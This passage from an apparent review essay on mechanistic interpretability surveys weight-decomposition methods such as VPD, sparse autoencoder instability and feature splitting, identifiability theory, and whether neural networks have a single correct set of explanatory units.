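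There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. For example, suppose a matrix maps three inputs to a plane, along the three directions from the earlier examples, which are 120 degrees apart. Its first row is (1, −0.5, −0.5) and its second is (0, 0.87, −0.87). We could split it by rows into two parts, or by columns into three, one for each input. If only one input is on at a time, the column split always uses one part, while the row split uses one part for the first input and both parts for each of the others. The column split is therefore sparser, even though it has more parts than the matrix has rows. Allowing these extra parts lets the method handle superposition.

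The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), sets four requirements:

- The parts, together with Δ, add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- Removing the unneeded parts, in any combination and by any amount, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The third requirement does the most to keep the method from producing made-up parts. Suppose someone makes up one part for each training input, each giving the right output for that input alone, and adds one more part so that all the parts sum to the original weights. Switching on only the matching part would reproduce the output for every training input, but the parts would be a lookup table and wouldn't explain how the network works. They fail the third requirement because leaving some of the other parts on would make the output wrong.

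### Learning which parts an input needs

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three main problems with attribution-based parameter decomposition, the first method of this kind. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network. Researchers had to specify in advance how many components an input should use. The method also used gradients to estimate each component's importance, and these estimates can be badly wrong.

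The stochastic method uses rank-one parts and trains a second network, the importance function, to predict which of them an input needs. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original network on an input and record its output.
2. Have the importance function give each part a score g, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed).
3. Multiply each part by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.
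4. Run the network with the resulting weights and compare its output with the original.
5. Adjust the parts and the importance function to bring the outputs closer together, while penalising high scores.

A part with a score of 1 always stays fully on, one with a score of 0.6 keeps at least 60% of its strength, and one with a score of 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully on. If the importance function scores a needed part too low, the output gets worse, and if it scores an unneeded part too high, the penalty increases. In the column split, turning on the first input should give scores of 1, 0 and 0.

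This recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, but random removals were too weak a test for language models. Many small errors that cancel out when parts are removed at random can add up when the selection is badly chosen. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, without further safeguards, removing some selections of supposedly unneeded parts made the output worse than random guessing. VPD therefore adds an optimiser that adjusts the r values to make the output as wrong as possible, and trains the decomposition to withstand these adjustments.

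An unrestricted optimiser would make the test too strict. Suppose that 100 circuits are idle on some input, and each adds 0.01 or −0.01 of noise. The total is typically around 0.1, but an optimiser that removes all the negative contributions can raise it to about 0.5. Idle circuits would then look important because the remaining noise all has the same sign. When testing a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same removals for a whole batch of texts. They say they don't have a satisfying answer to how much robustness to demand.

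VPD keeps its parts simple by making them rank-one and penalizing parts that the network needs often. The penalty is slightly larger for one part needed on half of all inputs than for two parts each needed on a quarter. Without this difference, two unrelated computations could share a part. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this penalty largely by trial and error, and they think a general measure of how simple a part is remains an open problem.

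### A language model in ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed 24 matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to activations and back. The method allowed up to 38,912 parts but used about 10,000. The model needed an average of 205 of these at each token.

The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text equally well.

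| Weights in use | Prediction loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The GPT-4 autoencoder mentioned earlier scored about 10% while replacing only one layer, so the last two figures may be better than they look. The comparison is rough because the models are very different.

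The worst-case results are more concerning. KL divergence measures how far two sets of predictions differ and is 0 when they are identical. It was 0.83 after the optimiser had taken 20 steps to find harmful removals, but 25 after 160 steps. The decomposition therefore satisfies the third requirement only when the search for harmful removals is fairly weak.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD raised the prediction loss less for the same number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or individual weights. But VPD learns to match the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to match the output of each MLP.

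When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's lead disappeared. Some transcoders that received the original model's activations raised the loss by only 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when these transcoders received activations containing errors from earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. The transcoders seem to have learned to work together under particular conditions rather than to imitate each MLP. VPD's training exposes it to many partly altered versions of the model, which helps explain why it was more stable.

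### Attention across several heads

Weight decomposition has a clearer advantage in attention layers, which have been hard for activation-based methods. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key, computed at an earlier one, and the result determines how much information the head takes from the earlier token. Each layer has one matrix for the queries of all its heads and another for their keys, so a single part can span several heads.

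In the second layer, VPD found a query part and a key part that the model needs at nearly every token. Together they direct attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's six heads. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so someone studying the heads separately would probably label it the previous-token head and miss the other heads' contribution. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part made almost no difference.

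Another query part responds to most uses of "is", "seems" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only when the verb follows "it" or "there", as in "it is likely" or "there is a problem". A query affects attention only when it matches a key, and two key parts provide that match, one for "it" and the other mainly for "there". The query part's importance scores point to a narrower role than detecting linking verbs, which is the label we would give it based on its responses alone. It performs this narrower role crudely, since it can connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

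### How the model predicts "her"

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the parts fixed and searched for the smallest set of them that would still produce this word.

With all other parts switched off, six parts were enough to predict "her", and its probability rose to 0.895. But when an optimiser chose how much of the other parts to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the right word but can't counteract the parts of the model that make other words more likely.

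Repeating the search with worst-case removals gave a circuit of 150 parts, which kept the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of test. Its two strongest routes to "her" contain almost exactly the six parts from the smaller circuit. One route carries information about being female from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. Removing the final part of this route from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". The other route responds to "lost" as a verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

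For "The prince lost", the search found 160 parts, 95 of which were also in the princess circuit. It also found a six-part circuit that predicted "his" even on the princess sentence. This suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns. The researchers traced only the strongest routes, so most of the 150 parts remain unexplained.

The circuit diagrams also simplify the connections between parts by giving each connection a single strength for one prompt, but the neurons between two matrices can combine signals nonlinearly. Even a correct list of parts would therefore not fully describe the computation.

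### Editing the weights by hand

If a part reads one direction and writes another, it should be possible to change what it writes without changing when it responds. Bushnaq and colleagues found several parts in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely to the same character elsewhere. They then changed the direction that one of these parts writes so that the model would continue with "o", which makes a surprised face.

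The edit worked, with some side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disrupted the text around an emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disrupted text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA disrupted both less. They describe the emoticon task as cherry-picked, so the result shows that manual edits are possible, but not that they usually work this well.

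### Where the task comes back in

VPD starts from the weights without being given pronouns, emoticons or any algorithm to look for, so it seems to be a structure-first method. However, it also depends on the training text, because a part counts as needed only if removing it changes the model's predictions on that text. This criterion is close to the first sense of "task" introduced earlier, the training objective. They differ because VPD preserves the model's own predictions, including the wrong ones.

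VPD's search therefore includes a version of Harding's second criterion, that the network uses the information, whereas the user of a sparse autoencoder has to test for use afterwards. But VPD's units depend on the training text. If that text contained no emoticons, nothing would lead VPD to separate the parts that handle them.

Some researchers choose the text to suit a particular question. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the stochastic method to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active parts. Suppressing two of them made "basketball" less likely after Bryant's name, and suppressing another did the same for "golf" after Woods's. But they warn that with so little data, training can fill the unused parts with a new computation that gives the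 same answers. To make this harder, they replaced only some layers at a time.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) developed this approach into targeted parameter decomposition, which trains on the chosen data and general text together. On the chosen data, a few rank-one parts have to reproduce the model's output. On general text, a catch-all component in each matrix can handle the rest of the computation. This discourages the parts from interfering on text where they aren't needed.

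They used it to extract the parts that handle CSS, a language for styling web pages, from the same four-layer model. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and returned 1,638 parts. With only these parts, the model behaved much as before on CSS but broke down on English and Python. One part responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

A 12-layer model completes "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with the standard abbreviations "np" and "pd". Swapping the output directions in two pairs of parts made the model import numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np", with hardly any effect on other text. The training had not rewarded this result, so it is better evidence than accurate reconstruction.

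Vigouroux and Sharkey call their method unsupervised because the user supplies inputs but no measure of success and no theory of the task. That description is accurate if "task" means a hypothesised algorithm, but if it means a chosen behaviour, the user has already specified it, at least roughly, by choosing the inputs.

That choice also affects which units the method finds. On the numpy and pandas prompts, the full decomposition of the four-layer model uses 1,708 parts, while the targeted decomposition finds 77. Parts that always act together on the chosen data can merge into one. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore advise choosing data that splits the parts as finely as the user wants.

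A toy network shows how this happens. Five inputs pass through two dimensions, and a matrix in the middle leaves both dimensions unchanged. When the target data contained one input, the method found one part of this matrix, along that input's direction. With the same weights but three inputs in the target data, it recovered the whole matrix, which takes two parts.

The targeted method can also miss backup mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained another toy network to copy a number in two separate attention layers, either of which was enough on its own. Their method missed many of the parts involved, because it needed only one working copy and the catch-all could absorb the other. They found signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Someone trying to erase knowledge from a model could delete every part the method found and leave a second copy working.

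### Larger models

The model that VPD fully decomposes is tiny by current standards, and even the 12-layer model has only 85 million weights outside its token tables. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that decomposing leading models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known answers to guide the engineering.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied weight decomposition to larger models by using activations as well as weights. They argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions, and that activations can help to choose between them. Their method learns a sparse dictionary of activation features alongside the weight parts and pairs each part with one latent, which switches it on and off. The parts have to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal doesn't need to pass through the rest of the model.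 They decomposed all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small, but only one in Qwen-3-8B, the largest model they tested, which has about eight billion weights.

They also ran VPD on one matrix from each of three models. They measured interpretability by asking a language model to pick out which of five examples didn't belong to a part. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | VPD |
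|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Cao and colleagues then removed parts that seemed to affect a chosen activation feature. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the parts their own method had found was 6.7 times as specific to the feature as removing random parts. Removing VPD's parts was 0.9 times as specific, no better than removing random ones.

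These results are bad for VPD, but they come from the developers of a competing method, and VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. In Goodfire's own tests on the four-layer model, VPD's parts were about as interpretable as the latents of ordinary transcoders, as long as the researchers ignored very low importance scores.

Cao and colleagues also dropped much of what distinguished VPD. Their loss doesn't require the parts to add up to the original weights, or the output to stay nearly the same however the unneeded parts are removed. They left out VPD's losses for these properties after finding that those losses had mixed or negative effects. They also count transcoders as a special case of their approach, which makes it hard to separate decomposing weights from decomposing activations.

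Scale may not be the only obstacle. Researchers can compare the parts found in a toy network with mechanisms they already know, but nobody knows the full set of mechanisms in a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues describe parts that meet their requirements as strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They are also unsure whether a single correct set exists, partly because separate runs of VPD agree only to some extent.

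## Whether there is one correct set of units

Both camps tend to assume that a network has one correct set of units. Task-first researchers talk about finding the algorithm that a network implements, and many structure-first researchers have hoped to list all of its features. Williams and colleagues call this assumption the "One True Decomposition" and describe it as unexamined.

The assumption that there is one correct set of units holds only if the units are identifiable, meaning that only one set fits the data and meets the stated criteria. If two different sets do, either the criteria are too weak or there is no single correct set.

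### Every explanation of one small network

Méloux and colleagues tested this on a network small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They began with circuits. They listed every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, removed everything else, and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR. Of these circuits, 85 did so perfectly. They then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, by looking for a gate whose output matched each neuron's activation. The average circuit had 536 consistent readings, which makes 45,543 in total. (An overview diagram in the paper gives 25 "unique abstractions" instead, perhaps because it counts each arrangement of gates only once.)

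They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. One evaluates the statements "at least one input is on" and "the inputs are not both on", and outputs 1 if both are true. The other evaluates "only A is on" and "only B is on", and outputs 1 if either is true.

| A | B | At least one on | Not both on | Only A on | Only B on | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
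| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms have no intermediate variable in common. Méloux and colleagues tried every way of assigning groups of neurons to these variables and found 159 assignments with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1, including at least one for each algorithm. A researcher who had thought of only one of the algorithms would have got a perfect score and had no reason to look further.

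The 159 assignments are evidence against the task-first approach, because the behaviour didn't determine the algorithm, nor did the algorithm determine which neurons carry its variables. The 85 circuits and their interpretations are evidence against finding a circuit first and then interpreting it. These results don't directly apply to methods like sparse autoencoders, which don't start from a chosen behaviour as that kind of circuit-finding does.

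The raw counts probably exaggerate the problem, because they treat two circuits that differ by one nearly idle connection as separate, although few people would call them rival explanations. But the two XOR algorithms are rivals, and Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

The number of explanations also grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. But training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more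 tasks, so it's hard to say which effect would be larger.

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but some researchers have looked for alternative circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the statistics of the input while keeping the task the same, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. This result is fairly harmless, since any of the circuits would do. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, all within defensible limits, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. This is worse because it means that an analyst's choices can change the explanation.

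Whether there is one correct set of units may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain neuron groups in models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Sparse autoencoders have a different uniqueness problem, because the latents they learn depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting. For example, a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as ordinary characters, became three latents in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text. On its own, feature splitting might be harmless, since the larger dictionary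 could be describing the same features in more detail.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger autoencoders do more than split the units of smaller ones into finer units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity separately.

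To test completeness, they moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, which they call stitching. They took latents from a GPT-2 small SAE with 1,536 latents and added them, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. If the reconstruction improved, the added latent contributed new information. The reconstruction got worse if the latent only repeated information the smaller SAE already had, because the SAE then counted it twice.

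The cosine similarity between latents' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was a good guide to which of these would happen. The 657 latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary usually helped. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

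As expected, a dictionary with 768 entries left things out, and the same happened at each doubling up to 12,288. Leask and colleagues could turn each dictionary into the next by adding the new latents and then swapping the overlapping ones. Some of the overlapping latents in the larger dictionary resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents.

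To test whether an SAE's latents can be broken into smaller parts, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each of the first SAE's 49,152. The latent for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

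The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. So smaller dictionaries miss some information, larger ones combine pieces that smaller ones keep separate, and no size in between is clearly right. But the pieces may not be the true units either. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the pieces may not fully account for the Einstein latent. A meta-SAE is also an SAE itself, so it may combine things for the same reason the first one did.

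### Colour and shape

That reason is the sparsity penalty. It can favour a single latent for two properties that nearly always occur together, as noted earlier, but it can also do so for properties that vary independently. Suppose a network represents the colour and shape of an object along perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. In the plane of "blue" and "square", a blue square has the activation

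(1, 1) = 1 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1)

An SAE with separate latents for blue and square gives each a value of 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. An SAE could instead have a single latent for blue squares. Its direction must have length one, so it is about (0.71, 0.71), and the latent must have a value of √2, or about 1.41, to reconstruct the same activation. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is smaller with the single latent.

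With three colours and three shapes, the choice looks like this:

| Dictionary | Latents needed | Active per object | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes separately | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent per coloured shape | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

An SAE with only six latents can't give each of the nine colour-shape combinations its own latent, so training favours separate latents for colour and shape. With nine latents, the SAE can lower its loss by using one for each combination. A top-k rule, which has no sparsity penalty, also favours these combined latents when it allows few active latents, because each object then needs one active latent instead of two.

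Suppose the next layer reads only colour. It takes the dot product of the activation with the blue direction and gets 1, or equivalently 1.41 × 0.71 from the composite latent. The SAE's loss doesn't depend on what the next layer reads, so the SAE learns the composites anyway. A researcher who switched off the "blue square" latent would see the network stop treating the object as blue, and might conclude that the network uses the concept of a blue square.

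More varied data doesn't necessarily help. If half of the examples are colours without shapes, the activations of the six separate latents sum to 1.5 on average. An SAE with twelve latents could use nine for the coloured shapes and three for the plain colours, lowering the average sum to 1.21.

A task-first researcher could settle this case by swapping the colour coordinate between a blue square and a red circle. If the network's output follows the colour regardless of shape, colour is the better unit. However, the researcher can only run this test after thinking of colour as a possible unit.

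### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Even at a fixed size, an SAE's dictionary depends partly on chance, because training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched each latent with a partner in the other SAE, and counted the pair as shared if their encoder directions and decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7.

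Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other run.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the second SAE responded to characters inside longer, often foreign words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would not have found the first latent.

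In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. The agreement is probably higher partly because they used a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule, which compared only the decoder directions.

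Removing the latents in that last group also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Latents in that group often responded to word fragments or punctuation, while stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader topics.

The unstable latents' directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 made-up features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a typical latent for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, so each run may find a different set. In such cases, the plane is a better candidate for the unit than any direction within it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't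 claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

The type of SAE also makes a difference, as these results for GPT-2 show. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Latents in at most 5% of other runs | Latents in at least 95% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
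| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3.4% | 62% |

The ReLU version is very stable but reconstructs activations less well. Stability also doesn't show that a latent is correct, since every run on the coloured shapes might find the same nine composites. But it does rule out some bad results. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although a language model's descriptions of the latents still scored well.

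### What theory says about recovering hidden factors

Statisticians knew about this kind of ambiguity long before SAEs. Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. A plot of many samples is a round cloud. We can replace the factors with

(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2

and these are also independent, with the same distribution and the same round cloud. The samples give us no way to tell which pair is the original.

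In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a much more general version of this. Almost any set of independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that each new factor depends on all the old ones but the data look the same. So without further assumptions, no unsupervised method can be guaranteed to recover the original factors, however much data it has.

Sparsity is one such assumption. If each factor is usually zero and the two are rarely active together, the samples lie mostly along two lines instead of in a round cloud, and those lines reveal the factors. SAEs are designed for this situation. The sparsity assumption fails for the coloured shapes because colour and shape are always active together.

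Sparse units are provably identifiable under stronger conditions. Hu and colleagues, whose limit on overlap appeared earlier, show that a type of SAE with thresholds can identify the right directions if every activation is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular ones. Their limit on overlap guarantees only that an activation has one description within a given dictionary. Both dictionaries for the coloured shapes satisfy it if we measure overlap by ordinary cosine similarity. Two of the separate latents are active at a time, so their limit is 1/3, and they have no overlap. Only one composite is active at a time, so the limit is 1, and the composites for a blue square and a blue circle overlap by 0.5.

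It's also unclear whether ordinary SAEs meet the conditions in these proofs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that researchers don't know whether SAEs learn dictionaries with low enough overlap. The encoder, which is close to linear, may also be too simple to find the sparsest description even when the dictionary is correct.

More varied data can help where sparsity doesn't. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't tell which by looking at or weighing them, but we can by using a magnet. Likewise, what we can identify in a network depends on the changes we can make or observe.

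For the coloured shapes, we could collect pairs of objects that differ only in colour. Changing the colour from blue to red shifts the activation by the red direction minus the blue direction, whatever the shape. With separate latents, the same two latents describe this change for every shape, while the composite dictionary needs a different pair for each shape. A method that looks for the fewest units to explain all the changes would therefore choose the separate colour latents.

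Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown set of concepts. Under certain assumptions, they provably recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But they can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data.

Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report an equivalence class, meaning all the answers their evidence can't distinguish. For an unstable group of SAE latents, that might be a plane instead of a list of directions. Intervening on the network can make the class smaller, as the colour swap does, but measuring an SAE's reconstruction error can't.

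### The same task with almost any geometry

Starting from the task does not supply the missing assumption, because different networks can perform the same task with very different activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that activations can differ in this way for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions, which are simple enough to analyse completely.

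In the smallest case, a network multiplies its input by w₁ to get a hidden value, and then multiplies that by w₂. If an input of 1 has to produce an output of 4, any weights with w₁w₂ = 4 will do. The hidden value can be 2, with weights 2 and 2, or 100, with weights 100 and 0.04. In a larger network, the first layer can also rotate, stretch or skew the activations, provided that the second layer undoes the change:

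W₁ → QW₁ and W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹

Here Q is any invertible matrix. The network can also keep irrelevant information about the input in its hidden layer, as long as the second layer cancels it out. As a result, the activations can take almost any arrangement. For example, Braun and colleagues took a network that places items in a hierarchy and arranged its hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. In a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, they arranged the activations for 1,024 images in the shape of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

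These elephants show that we can't infer a network's units from its input-output behaviour, not that a single network has several correct sets of units. Researchers therefore have to examine the network itself. The problem is a more extreme version of the one with the circuits M and M*, which gave the same answers using different variables. It's also a reason to be careful when comparing networks by the similarity of their activations, because two networks that do the same thing may look different.

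In practice, training seems to avoid activations unrelated to the task. Braun and colleagues found that requiring a network to tolerate noise in its weights pushes it towards activations that reflect the task, whereas requiring it to perform well on new data or tolerate noise in its inputs does not. In the smallest case, with two weights, random noise in the weights adds an error that grows with w₁² + w₂². That sum is 8 for weights of 2 and 2, but about 10,000 for 100 and 0.04, although both pairs have the same product.

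The linear networks that best tolerate noise in their weights all have the same arrangement of activations, apart from rotations and reflections. A rotation changes the value of every neuron but not the distances between inputs. This fits with Shea's preference for clusters over neurons, and with the experiment in which networks trained on colours placed the same samples close together. But researchers still have to decide how to divide the arrangement into units.

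### Does decomposing the weights give one answer?

Supporters of parameter decomposition reply more directly that their method doesn't split features. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this follows from requiring the output to stay the same whichever unneeded parts are left on, the same requirement that rules out lookup tables. If a decomposition replaced one mechanism with many narrow parts, leaving several of them on would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

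They checked this by allowing between half and four times as many parts as in their main run. The number of parts the model needed at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of latents in use in transcoders grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that the number of parts reflects something about the model and not just the researcher's settings. The evidence comes mainly from one small language model, although they report the same pattern in every other model they tried.

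Agreement across seeds is much weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues took each direction from one run, found the most similar direction in another, and averaged the similarities. The last column gives the same average for directions before training.

| Method | Average best similarity | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, directions the parts read | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, directions the parts write | 0.48 | 0.13 |
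| VPD, whole parts | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 | |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 | |

The results of different VPD runs agree far more than expected by chance, and slightly more than those of transcoders that are also trained on the final output. They agree much less than those of transcoders trained in the usual way. Different VPD runs seem to need a similar number of parts without finding the same ones.

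Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much this matters. They suggest that networks may learn so well because many different solutions work, so several decompositions could be equally faithful. They would rather have a decomposition that is faithful to the mechanism than one that comes out the same every time.

### Different units for different purposes

Pluralists don't expect a single correct set of units. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists and neuroscientists describe mechanisms at several levels, and that no level is the only truly mechanistic one. On this view, someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of Einstein might use the Einstein latent, while someone studying how the model represents nationality might prefer the pieces that make up that latent. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that works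 best for their purpose.

I find this convincing for dictionary size, but it doesn't cover Méloux and colleagues' XOR network.

They held the purpose and the method of simplification constant, and still found explanations that contradicted one another. A pluralist could borrow their comparison to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If two explanations agree on every prediction that matters for some purpose, it may be fine to use either.

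A useful but incomplete dictionary is not enough for some purposes. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of a model's features could help show that the model will never lie. An incomplete dictionary can't support that kind of guarantee, because the relevant feature might appear only in a larger dictionary or one trained with a different seed.

### Stricter criteria

The other response is to set stricter requirements for explanations until only one meets them. Méloux and colleagues suggest using causal abstraction more fully, so that an explanation has to account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. This would probably eliminate many of their 85 circuits, which only had to work on their own, but nobody has shown that it would leave exactly one.

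*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes five criteria for dictionaries. Each latent should represent one concept, no two latents should represent the same concept, the dictionary should cover every concept, no latents should be dead, and only a few should be active on any input. In many existing SAEs, the latents that matter most, those that account for the largest share of the activation, tend to be harder to interpret and more redundant.

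These criteria would largely determine the units if we already had a list of concepts. But Zhang and Wang define the list at a chosen level of detail, and either dictionary for the coloured shapes can meet the criteria, depending on whether "blue square" counts as one concept or two. The units therefore still depend on the researcher's purpose, through the choice of concepts.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address the easier question of whether two networks run the same algorithm, without having to say what it is. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour, then compare the activations. If the two networks run the same algorithm, each should be no more similar to its own variants than to the other network's variants.

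They tested this on six handwritten algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. The method could tell the algorithms apart when it had 100 networks for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms.

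The method also gave sensible results for language models that had to predict who receives something in sentences such as "John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. To make the variants, however, Sun and Toneva had to know which components don't matter. For the language models, they relied on circuits that other researchers had found.

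## Whether a test can confirm a computation the network does not perform

The main objection to the task-first approach is that its tests could confirm an algorithm that the network doesn't run at all. This would be a worse problem than having two rival explanations that may both be true of the network in some sense. The approach's best evidence is a high interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), but researchers get that score by training an alignment map to achieve it, and a powerful enough map can do the computation that they attribute to the network.

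### A map that contains the answers

An alignment map translates activations into coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. It has to be reversible, so that researchers can swap some coordinates and translate the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this is the only limit on the map, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

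- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

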